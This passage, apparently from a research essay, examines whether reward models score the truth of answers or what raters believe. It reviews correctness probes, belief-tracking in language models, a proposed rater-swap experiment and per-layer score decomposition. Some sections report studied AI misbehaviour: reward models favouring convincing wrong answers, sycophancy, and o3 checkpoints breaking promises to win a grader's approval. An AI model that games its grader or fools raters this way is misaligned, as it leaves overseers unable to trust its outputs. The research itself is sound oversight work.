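A positive reading means that the activation lies on the right-answer side of the midpoint. Logistic regression and difference-in-means can find different directions. Suppose one number in the activation rises with both correctness and length, another rises with length alone, and right and wrong answers are equally long on average. Logistic regression will subtract the second number from the first to cancel out the effect of length. Difference-in-means gives the second number no weight, because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

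The choice of training answers matters more than the formula. If the same topics appear in training and testing, a probe can succeed by learning, for example, that the geometry answers were mostly right and the number theory answers mostly wrong, so the researcher should test on new topics. Training should also include all four combinations of correctness and rater verdict. In disagreement cases, the rater rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, so a correctness probe trained only on those cases is a rater-belief probe with its sign reversed. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, avoided the same problem when comparing pairs of language models by training on all questions and using the disagreement subset only for testing. Giving the four combinations equal weight in training also removes the correlation between correctness and the rater's verdict.

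### The models that err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the main historical test of such probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Every prompt contained a name. They trained the models to give the correct answer if the name was Alice, and the answer given by a fixed wrong rule if it was Bob. For sums, Bob's rule accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. For film and product reviews, it calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Such rules resemble a hurried rater's shortcuts more than random errors would.

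Mallen and colleagues fitted seven kinds of linear probe on Alice's questions, five of them with correct labels and two without labels, and tested them on Bob's. As on Jayabahu's ally trials, the correct answer to Alice's questions is also the model's output, so a probe could follow either. The probes mostly followed the correct answer. To measure how well, the researchers compared each probe's AUROC for the truth with two reference points:

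share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's questions. The floor is the AUROC of a probe that is trained to predict Bob's answers and predicts the truth poorly. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

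That best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. It runs the model on each question twice, once with each possible answer appended, and gives the probe both activations. Two unsupervised methods used the same pairs without correctness labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Both unsupervised methods recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when fitted to all questions, including hard ones that people might be unable to label. This is a serious weakness, because their supposed advantage is that they can use unlabelled questions.

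Results also varied considerably around these averages. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on reviews but only 40% on science questions. Varying the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, reduced the average over all methods from 63% to 41%. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Jayabahu's nearly inverted probes fit this pattern, since they came from a final layer and were also trained only where truth and output coincide. This is a problem for reward models because the reward head takes its input from the final layer.

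Reward models are probably a harder case than the Bob models. Mallen and colleagues trained every network on both correct and wrong answers, with a name in the prompt indicating which to give. A reward model gets a single set of labels in which the rater's mistakes are unmarked, so it may never learn to detect the errors that raters miss. The Bob models do show that training a network to output systematic errors need not remove the truth from its activations. A probe fitted directly to correct labels on Bob's questions reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's.

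### Where correctness probes transfer and where they fail

Later work has found information about correctness in the activations of many other language models. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged a Llama model's activations over whole solutions to mathematics problems and classified the solutions as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes on models trained to reason at length had AUROCs above 0.7 on new questions from the same dataset, and above 0.9 for the largest model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Both studies probed activations on text that already contained reasoning, as a reward model's input also does.

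Probes transfer less reliably between subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model wrote its answer, whether the answer would be right. The probes also worked for questions about cities and the birth years of notable people, where they beat predictors based on the text of the question by at least 5 and 10 AUROC points respectively. They did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, however much trivia they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that error detectors generalise between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single truthfulness feature that works for every task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision. Servedio et al. (2025) warn that studies of truth in activations often use synthetic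 statements, which makes their results a poor guide to text that models write themselves.

A change of context can also move the direction that a probe relies on. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compared language models under instructions to be honest and instructions to lie. The direction separating true from false statements was similar in the early layers but began to rotate in the middle ones. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found this in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more broadly. Fine-tuning that gave the model a persona did not rotate the direction comparably. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes from a base model worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions. Training a reward model is also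 fine-tuning, but it is unclear from these results how much it rotates the direction.

The most relevant result for fooled raters is in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which computed difference-in-means directions from 50 labelled questions for each of 12 language models. On three benchmarks of ordinary knowledge, the direction was always less accurate than the model's own choice of answer, by 3.4 to 26 points, and seemed to be a readout of that choice. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular falsehoods, the direction was more accurate than the model's output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. So on the questions that most often mislead people, the activations were usually a more accurate source of the correct answer than the output.

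However, the directions from TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to those from the knowledge benchmarks, so a probe fitted to ordinary questions would have missed most of this information. If reward models are similar, a researcher who trains a probe on answers that raters judge correctly could wrongly conclude that a network cannot detect popular errors.

### What else a probe can pick up

A probe may succeed by computing correctness itself. When a reward model is given "327 + 471 = 798", its activations must contain the three numbers in some form, and a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to extract them and check the sum, even if the reward model never checks it.

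In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that it got about half of them wrong. Probes on the deeper layers recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, whereas probes that copied the model's answer would have been right about half the time. Probes trained on layer 5 recovered individual digits of the numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could recover the sum that early. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available.

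This makes it less likely that the probes computed the sums entirely by themselves, but deeper layers might hold the same digits in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum. Their study also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. The model arranges digits roughly in a circle, so a linear probe that treated the digit as a quantity failed at every layer, while one that treated the ten digits as separate categories worked.

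Control tasks, the standard safeguard that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels. They do not detect a probe that has learned to do the addition itself, because addition does not help it fit those labels. It is safer to restrict the probe to a linear map and check at which layer it starts to work, as in the arithmetic study.

A probe can also respond to the topic or difficulty of a question. Ashuach and colleagues used one language model's activations on a question to predict whether a second model would answer it correctly. This worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, because the models succeed or fail together on 75% to 80% of questions. On the remaining questions, a model's own activations were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026)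 found that activations predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt. It describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". A reward-model study can rule out difficulty as an explanation by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

It is harder to rule out that the probe tracks likelihood instead of correctness. A language model's activations carry information about how likely a text is, and familiar truths tend to be more likely than random falsehoods, but popular misconceptions are familiar too. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to error detection based on the models' outputs raised AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06, with the smallest gains on a task where the output-based detector was already close to perfect. For a reward model, the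 researcher can calculate each answer's likelihood under the original language model and check whether the correctness probe still works among answers of similar likelihood.

Coherence is another possible substitute for correctness, since a consistent rater's beliefs are coherent too. Contrast-consistent search uses no checked labels, so nothing in the method favors the truth over such beliefs.

### Probes fitted to people's preferences

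A probe can pass all these controls and still measure rater belief if its labels come from raters. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest study of this kind, examines language models prompted to judge other models' answers. On LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 such judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6%.

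Much of this gain came from surface cues, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other cues, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about which answer was better that their verdicts did not reflect. The probes' advantage disappeared on two tasks where the judge graded one answer at a time, as a reward model does.

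In this study, "better" means better according to a human label, which Mukherjee and Sitaram treat as a noisy target. On LLMBar the label is probably close to quality, because the benchmark's creators deliberately made one answer worse. Ordinary preference data have no such safeguard. A probe that predicted ordinary preference labels perfectly would rank the disagreement cases backwards, just as a score that follows rater belief does. Higher agreement with human preferences is direct evidence that the activations predict preferences, but only indirect evidence that they contain information about quality.

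The same caution applies to the few probes that researchers have run on reward models. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, come closest to testing for correctness. They froze a range of reward models and trained a linear classifier on the final activation, which is the input to the reward head, to predict whether an answer was correct. Accuracy was between 65% and 75%. A reward model based on Mistral 7B scored 74.5%, while an ordinary Mistral chat model of the same size scored 62.5%, which suggests that reward training can make correctness easier to read from the activations. But the labels were annotators' correctness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. If an annotator missed an error, the answer was still labelled correct, so the classifier learned to predict perceived correctness.

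Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which properties a reward model relies on. They grouped activations by their ratings and measured how close a new activation was to each group's average, taking closeness as a sign of reliance. Closeness does not establish reliance, because two activations can be close in thousands of directions that the reward head ignores.

Other probes on reward models have had different aims. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fitted a probe to preference labels to compare training methods, and notes that the probe cannot separate individual factors such as verbosity. Mukherjee and Sitaram included nine reward models in their collection and found that a reading from a middle layer had a correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score did. Picking the best of many layers can inflate such a difference, and these labels were also preferences.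 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 study, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, on agreement with the user, which is a surface cue. None of these studies fits a probe to independently checked answers and tests it on answers that fooled a rater.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to fill this gap could use an open reward model, such as the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, and the language model it was built from. It needs several raters per answer, so that rater belief can be measured as the proportion who approve, rather than as a single yes or no. It also needs many more cases where correctness and rater belief disagree than a random sample would supply. With 80 convincing wrong answers and 20 unconvincing right ones, a probe with no information about correctness could easily have an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.64. With 200 of each, the range narrows to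 about 0.44 to 0.56.

The researcher would train one probe to predict correctness and another to predict rater approval, giving equal weight to the four combinations of correct or incorrect and approved or rejected. The researcher would then test both probes on new topics, using answers that were incorrect but approved or correct but rejected. Running the same probes on the original language model would show whether reward training had strengthened, weakened or rotated the direction for correctness. The baselines would be shuffled labels, features of the text and the answer's likelihood.

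Part of the test set could use a design from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). In its sycophancy data, a user asserts either a true or a false claim and the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right," so the probe cannot use the reply's length or style. The dataset keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because the assistant might otherwise agree with a false claim out of ignorance. For the reward model, the researcher would add false claims that most raters believe.

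The last step is to compare the probe with the score, using right and wrong answers to the same question that equal shares of raters approved. If correctness has its own weight in the score, the right answers should score higher on average. That difference could also come from some other property of the answers, so only an intervention on the activations can confirm that correctness is responsible. Checking whether the score ranks disagreement cases correctly is not enough, because a score can depend on correctness and still fail. For example, if correctness adds one point and convincing the rater adds two, every convincing wrong answer ranks above every unconvincing right one.

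A probe might fail to detect correctness on the disagreement cases. If flexible probes at several layers and positions also failed, the network probably could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones there. In that case, its score could not track quality on those answers, but a high score for a convincing error would not be evidence that it tracks rater belief either, as with the undetected gap in the proof. The result would count slightly against the hypothesis that the score tracks quality, because learning to detect such errors would have helped a network that tracked quality.

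A probe might instead be able to read correctness from the network even though correctness has no effect on the score. This would be strong evidence against the quality hypothesis. It would be consistent with a score that tracks rater belief, but also with one that adds up surface cues. Telling these apart requires evidence about whether the network represents what the rater will think.

Even if correctness is readable and affects the score, both hypotheses remain possible, because an estimate of correctness also helps predict a rater who catches some errors. Ordinary language models may also contain readable information about correctness that affects their output. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that under 1% of the numbers in an activation were enough to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Setting the most predictive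 1% to zero, one layer at a time, reduced accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while doing the same to a random 1% had almost no effect. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the predictive numbers may simply be unusually large ones. Even a firm result would show only that the network needs the information, not what it uses the information for.

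Errors that raters miss are the most informative cases for testing whether a reward model's score tracks quality or rater belief. If the score tracks quality, it should change with the network's estimate of correctness, whether or not raters catch the error. If it tracks rater belief, it should change for errors that raters catch but hardly at all for errors they miss, since the rater would approve the answer either way.

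## Looking for a representation of the rater

A reward model that predicts which errors raters will miss may contain an estimate of what the rater will conclude. Researchers could look for that estimate by training a probe on raters' verdicts instead of checked answers. But such a probe would nearly always succeed on a reward model, because the reward head is already a probe trained to predict raters' choices. A feature must therefore do more than predict approval to count as a representation of the rater's belief.

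### What a rater-belief feature would have to do

A rater-belief feature should predict what a particular rater would conclude about a polished proof with a gap that a rater with ten minutes would miss. If the same rater gets an afternoon, a mathematics degree or a program that checks proofs, the feature's reading should fall, although the text has not changed. The reading for a sound, clear proof should stay the same. This dependence on the rater distinguishes rater belief from persuasiveness, which researchers often treat as a property of the text alone.

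The feature should also differ from correctness on disagreement cases, being high for the convincing wrong proof and low for the terse right proof. It must feed into the reward head, directly or through later layers, so that changing the feature changes the score. A feature that meets every other condition without affecting the score is evidence about the network's abilities but not about what the score tracks.

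Existing probes on reward models do not test these conditions. Huo and colleagues, for example, probed six dimensions that all describe the output rather than the rater. The evidence that a network could represent a rater comes from language models.

### How language models track what others believe

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories in which a character misses an important event. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used similar stories to study the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. For each attention head, a component that moves information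 between positions in the text, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

The two labels agree when Noor sees the swap and are opposites when she misses it. With equal numbers of each, knowing the truth is no help in predicting Noor's belief. Many heads carried information about the truth. Most did no better than chance on the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. These heads held more than a list of the story's facts. Noor believes the true statement only if she saw the swap, and the false one only if she did not. No weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" gives that answer, so the network had combined the two before the probe read the result. (A network can also mix features in this way without using the mixture.)

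To test whether the model uses what its most informative attention heads encode, Zhu and colleagues shifted those heads' activations along various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
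| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, even though the probe could decode that belief. The direction that combined belief with falsehood worked best, but it may partly have pushed the model towards whichever answer was false. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, this direction raised accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change and lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character saw it. The share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

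*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) traces how a larger model works out such beliefs. The paper uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not tell. In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and 99% when the story stated who could observe whom. Each patching test used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

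Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is coffee. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already held the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation evidently held something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. The network retrieves the drink itself only afterwards, by attending back to where the story mentioned it, which the researchers call a lookback.

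The network uses another lookback to track what a character has seen. If Bob can observe Carla, the right answer about Bob's belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers copied activations from a story in which one character could observe the other into a story in which that character could not. Copying the activations at the sentence about who can observe whom changed the answer when done between layers 10 and 23, and copying them at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, copying at either place alone did not change the answer, but copying at both did. This suggests that the network leaves a marker at the sentence, carries a matching one forward, and can retrieve what the character saw only when the two match. Because each story had only two characters, the experiments could not establish exactly what the network retrieves.

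A reward model built from such a language model therefore starts out with machinery that could turn a description of a rater into an expectation of what the rater noticed. Researchers have to look in the right place to find it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave language models a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. The models then completed a sentence about Anna's belief or about the real color. The researchers found a small set of directions that held the color. In the main tests, directions fitted to answers about belief had 87% to 95% of their full effect on answers about reality, and vice versa. Another set of directions, at the end of the question, separated belief from reality by selecting which color to use. Removing the belief-selecting directions from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on Anna's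 belief from 96% to zero.

In another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the color words perfectly distinguished the believed color from the real one. So a probe can separate belief from reality at a place where the network does not choose between them. A reward model gets no question specifying which of the two to use. When the final sentence in this study mentioned neither belief nor reality, the models gave the real color in at least 75% of cases. Reward training could keep that default or replace it with a fixed preference for what the rater would believe.

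*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, extends the arrangement to counterfactual, fictional and past situations. Directions that separate belief from reality in a reward model might therefore respond to any departure from fact. The smaller CRISP reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, may also be too small to track a rater at all. Steele and colleagues tested whether models could work out a belief from what a character saw, and three models with 3 billion parameters failed while three with 7 billion succeeded.

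*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that larger and fine-tuned models represent others' beliefs better. These representations passed control tasks but were sensitive to prompt wording. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the representation of what an all-knowing observer would believe is more stable. A search that uses only one wording could therefore find a representation of correctness and miss one of rater belief, even if the network has both.

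### Raters who see everything and still get it wrong

The characters in these stories hold false beliefs because they missed an event. A rater of the flawed proof has seen every line, so predicting the verdict requires an estimate of the rater's skill. There is less evidence that language models use such an estimate. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models multiple-choice questions and added a user's wrong opinion about the answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model.

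Wang and colleagues also found that activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped, and concluded that the models do not encode expertise. That conclusion is too strong. They compared the activations after projecting them onto a few dimensions, which could easily hide a direction for expertise. The models also had to answer the questions themselves rather than predict what the user would accept. The result does show that mentioning a person's skill in a prompt may not affect the output.

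Language models can act on information about their grader, at least after enough reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents, which described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. But these models had been trained to earn a grader's approval, so information about the grader was useful to them. A reward model produces the grade, and its usual training data contain no information about the rater that it could use.

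### A probe for what people of an era believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes closer to a probe for the beliefs of a group of people. The study covers 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy.

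The researchers then compared this probe's direction with a truth probe's. Their cosine similarity was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The study gives about 0.023 as typical of random directions. The truth probe scored the two kinds of falsehood similarly, averaging −1.10 for those the character would have believed and −0.97 for the others. True statements accepted at the time averaged +0.41. It therefore seems possible for a network to represent "these people would believe this" separately from "this is true", as the belief hypothesis requires.

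The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks. Every statement the era probe had to classify was false, so truth could not have helped it tell them apart, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles. The era probe might also respond to the statements' content or style rather than represent anyone's beliefs. Discarded theories have names like aether and phlogiston, which appear in many histories of science, and newly invented falsehoods lack such names. The language model also wrote the two sets from different instructions.

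One safeguard is to check whether a classifier that sees only the words does as well as the probe. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) made this comparison for probes that detect when reasoning models agree with users' mistakes. For one model, Falcon-H1R, the word-based classifiers beat the probes by 8.7%. A stricter test of an era probe would keep the sentence fixed and change the era. For example, the probe should give the claim that bad air causes cholera a high reading for a doctor in 1840 and a low one for a doctor today.

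The role-playing study made a similar change and measured its effect on the truth probe. When a prompt told the model to be one of the historical characters, the probe's readings fell for every kind of statement. The average drop was 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed and 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. Changing the viewpoint can therefore shift a truth probe's readings too, so a researcher who varies the rater has to check that the correctness probe's readings stay the same.

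### What a failed search leaves open

Suppose a researcher looks for a rater-belief feature in a reward model and finds none. The model's score could still track rater belief, because predicting the verdicts of a single pool of raters does not require a representation of any rater. If a share s(k) of the labels comes from raters of type k, the chance that a randomly chosen rater approves answer x is

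P(approve x) = Σ s(k) · P(approve x, given type k)

If a fifth of the raters are experts who would approve the flawed proof 10% of the time, and the others would approve it 90% of the time, the overall chance of approval is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. To fit the labels, a network only needs to predict 0.74, not the separate rates for each group. It could do this by estimating how hard the gap in the proof is to spot, without representing who the rater is. Such a network would predict rater belief but still fail the test of changing its prediction when the rater changes.

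A network that adds up surface cues can also reproduce many of the raters' mistakes without estimating what anyone would conclude. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that models that write answers can consistently earn high rewards without representing reward at all.

### What a successful search leaves open

If the researcher finds such a feature, it may be left over from pretraining. The original language model may already track what characters know, and reward training need not remove this ability or connect it to the score. Running the same probe on the original model would show whether reward training made the feature stronger. A feature in the last activation has no effect on the score if its direction is at right angles to the reward head's weights. To find out whether a feature in an earlier layer affects the score, the researcher has to change the feature and see whether the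 score changes.

A feature that affects the score may still represent the user rather than the rater. Whether an explanation is good for a ten-year-old depends on what a ten-year-old knows, so a reward model that tracks quality should estimate what the reader will understand. Researchers should therefore describe the user and the rater separately in the prompt and vary only the description of the rater.

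A likelihood ratio, as in the earlier examples, shows roughly how little a search would settle, whether or not it found a rater-belief feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search would find one in 30% of models whose score tracks rater belief and in 20% of those whose score tracks quality. Starting from even odds, finding nothing would raise the probability of quality to 53%, and finding a feature would lower it to 40%.

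### The rater-swap experiment

A more informative experiment would use a task in which representing the rater helps the network. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, did something similar with small networks trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of one of four agents. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. In one dataset, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two at most 20% of the time. In another, each agent was reliable on a different set of operators. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the network's answer would be truthful, and tested them on new operators. The probes worked better on the first dataset, where the same agents were reliable for every operator.

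For reward models, two pools of raters could replace the agents. Novices would get three minutes per pair of answers and no tools, while experts would get an hour and could run code. The gap in skill between the pools should hold across many topics, as the gap between agents did in the dataset where Joshi and colleagues' probes worked better. A tag for the pool, such as "group K", would come before the question, so that a network that reads from left to right can use it while processing the answer. Both pools should judge the same pairs, or the network could use the tag as a clue to the topic. Training would use the ordinary loss. Where the pools choose differently, the network can fit both sets of choices only by using the tag.

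The researcher then changes the code and keeps the question and answer fixed. Comparing an answer's two scores directly would be a mistake, because training fixes scores only up to a constant that may differ between prompts, and the code is part of the prompt. The lead of one answer over another avoids this problem:

lead(k) = r(sound proof, pool k) − r(flawed proof, pool k)

swap effect = lead(experts) − lead(novices)

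Suppose both proofs are equally polished and only the experts would notice the gap. With the scores of 4 and 1 from the earlier example, the three explanations predict the following.

| What the score tracks | Lead under the novice code | Lead under the expert code | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rater belief | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface cues | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the mixed score a·C + b·B, the lead is a under the novice code and a + b under the expert code, so the swap effect depends only on b, the weight on rater belief. One other kind of network, which checks correctness under the expert code and counts surface cues under the novice code, would produce the same row as one that tracks rater belief. A proof with an obvious blunder would distinguish them, because novices would reject it. Under the novice code, a network that tracks novices' beliefs should therefore give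 the sound proof a lead of 3, while one that counts cues should give it none.

Each explanation also predicts something different inside the network.

| Measurement | Quality | Rater belief | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of correctness when the code changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same, if there is one |
| Estimate of approval for the proof with a gap, from novices to experts | May fall, with no effect on the score | Falls and lowers the score | Changes only with the weight on polish |
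| Copying the code's activations from an expert run into a novice run | No lead changes | The sound proof gains a lead over the proof with a gap | Equally polished proofs move together |
| Erasing the estimate of correctness | The sound proof loses its lead under both codes | It loses its lead wherever that pool would have caught the error | No lead changes |

Experts also make mistakes, so the expert code cannot replace an answer key. Some test answers should therefore contain errors that both pools miss.

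A network could also learn a separate scoring rule for each code without representing skill. To check, the researcher could add a pool whose training labels cover only algebra, then test the network on geometry under that pool's code. The researcher could also describe the raters' training, time and tools in words and hold out one combination, such as experts with three minutes, for testing. A network that estimates what a rater can detect should handle both tests, whereas separate rules for each pool and topic would not extend to the new cases.

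Two more models would serve as controls. One would train with the codes shuffled at random and should show no swap effect. The other would train on the same labels without codes, as ordinary reward models do. The second control is essential because the codes make a rater variable useful, so finding one in the coded model shows only that a reward model can learn it. The researcher would need to check whether the same directions affect the score of the model without codes. It would be more informative if the coded model only changed the weights on surface cues. If a network does not model the rater even when doing so would help it fit the labels, an ordinary reward model is less likely to do so.

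For a reward model that already exists, a researcher could borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues. The researcher would train one copy on documents describing raters who ran every program, and another on documents describing raters who only skimmed the code. If the scores of convincing but faulty programs then fell more in the first copy than in the second, the score would depend on information about the raters. The documents could also make the model more sensitive to errors in general, so the researcher would have to check that the difference between the copies was smaller for programs with blatant errors. A null result would mean little, because the reward model's original training never connected such descriptions with its labels.

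## Splitting the score into its parts

Probes can show what a reward model's activations contain, but not how much each part of the network adds to the score. The reward head is linear and the last activation is a sum of the layers' contributions, so the score is also a sum, and a researcher can examine its terms one at a time.

### Contributions by layer

Each layer adds two lists of numbers to the activation at the last token. One comes from the layer's attention heads, and the other from a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Call these lists a_l and m_l for layer l, and let e be the list that represents the token before the first layer. The final activation is then

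h = e + Σ (a_l + m_l)

Substituting this into the reward head's formula, r = w·h + b, gives

r = w·e + Σ (w·a_l + w·m_l) + b

Nadaf built the reward-lens library around this equation, which splits the score of a 32-layer model into 65 contributions and a constant. A contribution of 0.8 means that the corresponding part of the network moved the activation far enough along w to add 0.8 points to the score. Subtracting one answer's contributions from those of another answer to the same prompt splits the difference between their scores in the same way.

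The equation is slightly inexact because the network rescales the final activation before it reaches the head. Llama models divide the activation by a measure of its overall size, s, so each contribution is w·a_l / s or w·m_l / s (with some fixed weights folded into w). These terms still add up to the score, but s depends on the whole activation, so removing one term would change the others. The value of s also differs between answers. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of w, accepting a small inconsistency to keep the sums simple.

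Adding up the terms up to a given layer gives a provisional score at that depth. Nadaf tracked the preferred answer's lead through two open reward models, the Skywork model and ArmoRM, and recorded the depth at which it first reached half its final value. Both models have 32 layers, but ArmoRM scores answers on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The answer pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs for each category except verbosity, which had 95. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the recorded depth as a fraction of the network.

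| Category of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Skywork's preferences form at about 90% of depth in every category. ArmoRM's form earlier on average, at depths that vary much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's many objectives, but the method may also be partly responsible. ArmoRM has no single w, so the analysis used the average of its 19 directions, which only approximates the direction behind any particular score. Along this average direction, the correctness pairs had the smallest final lead (0.02, compared with 0.10 for safety) and the most variable depth. Random fluctuations can easily push such a small lead past its halfway point early on.

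We can infer little from these depths about whether either model tracks correctness, because the method detects information only once it lies along w. Skywork could detect a gap in a proof at layer 15, store the result in a direction orthogonal to w, and move it onto w at layer 29. It could just as well predict the rater's verdict or count headings in the middle layers and move that result onto w equally late. The parts of Skywork that contribute most to the score are also nearly the same for correctness as for safety or verbosity, and a part that contributes a lot need not be causally important.

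The method would be more informative on disagreement cases. If a terse but sound proof scored higher than a polished but flawed one at layer 25 but lower at layer 32, a researcher would have reason to look closely at what the last layers add.

### Contributions by feature

A layer does many things at once, so its total contribution has no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to split an activation into more meaningful parts, called features. It turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, often 16,384 or more, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature:

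h = Σ f_i·d_i + c + error

Here f_i is how active feature i is, d_i is the feature's direction, and c is a constant list. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. Taking the dot product with w gives

r = Σ f_i·(w·d_i) + (w·c + b) + w·error

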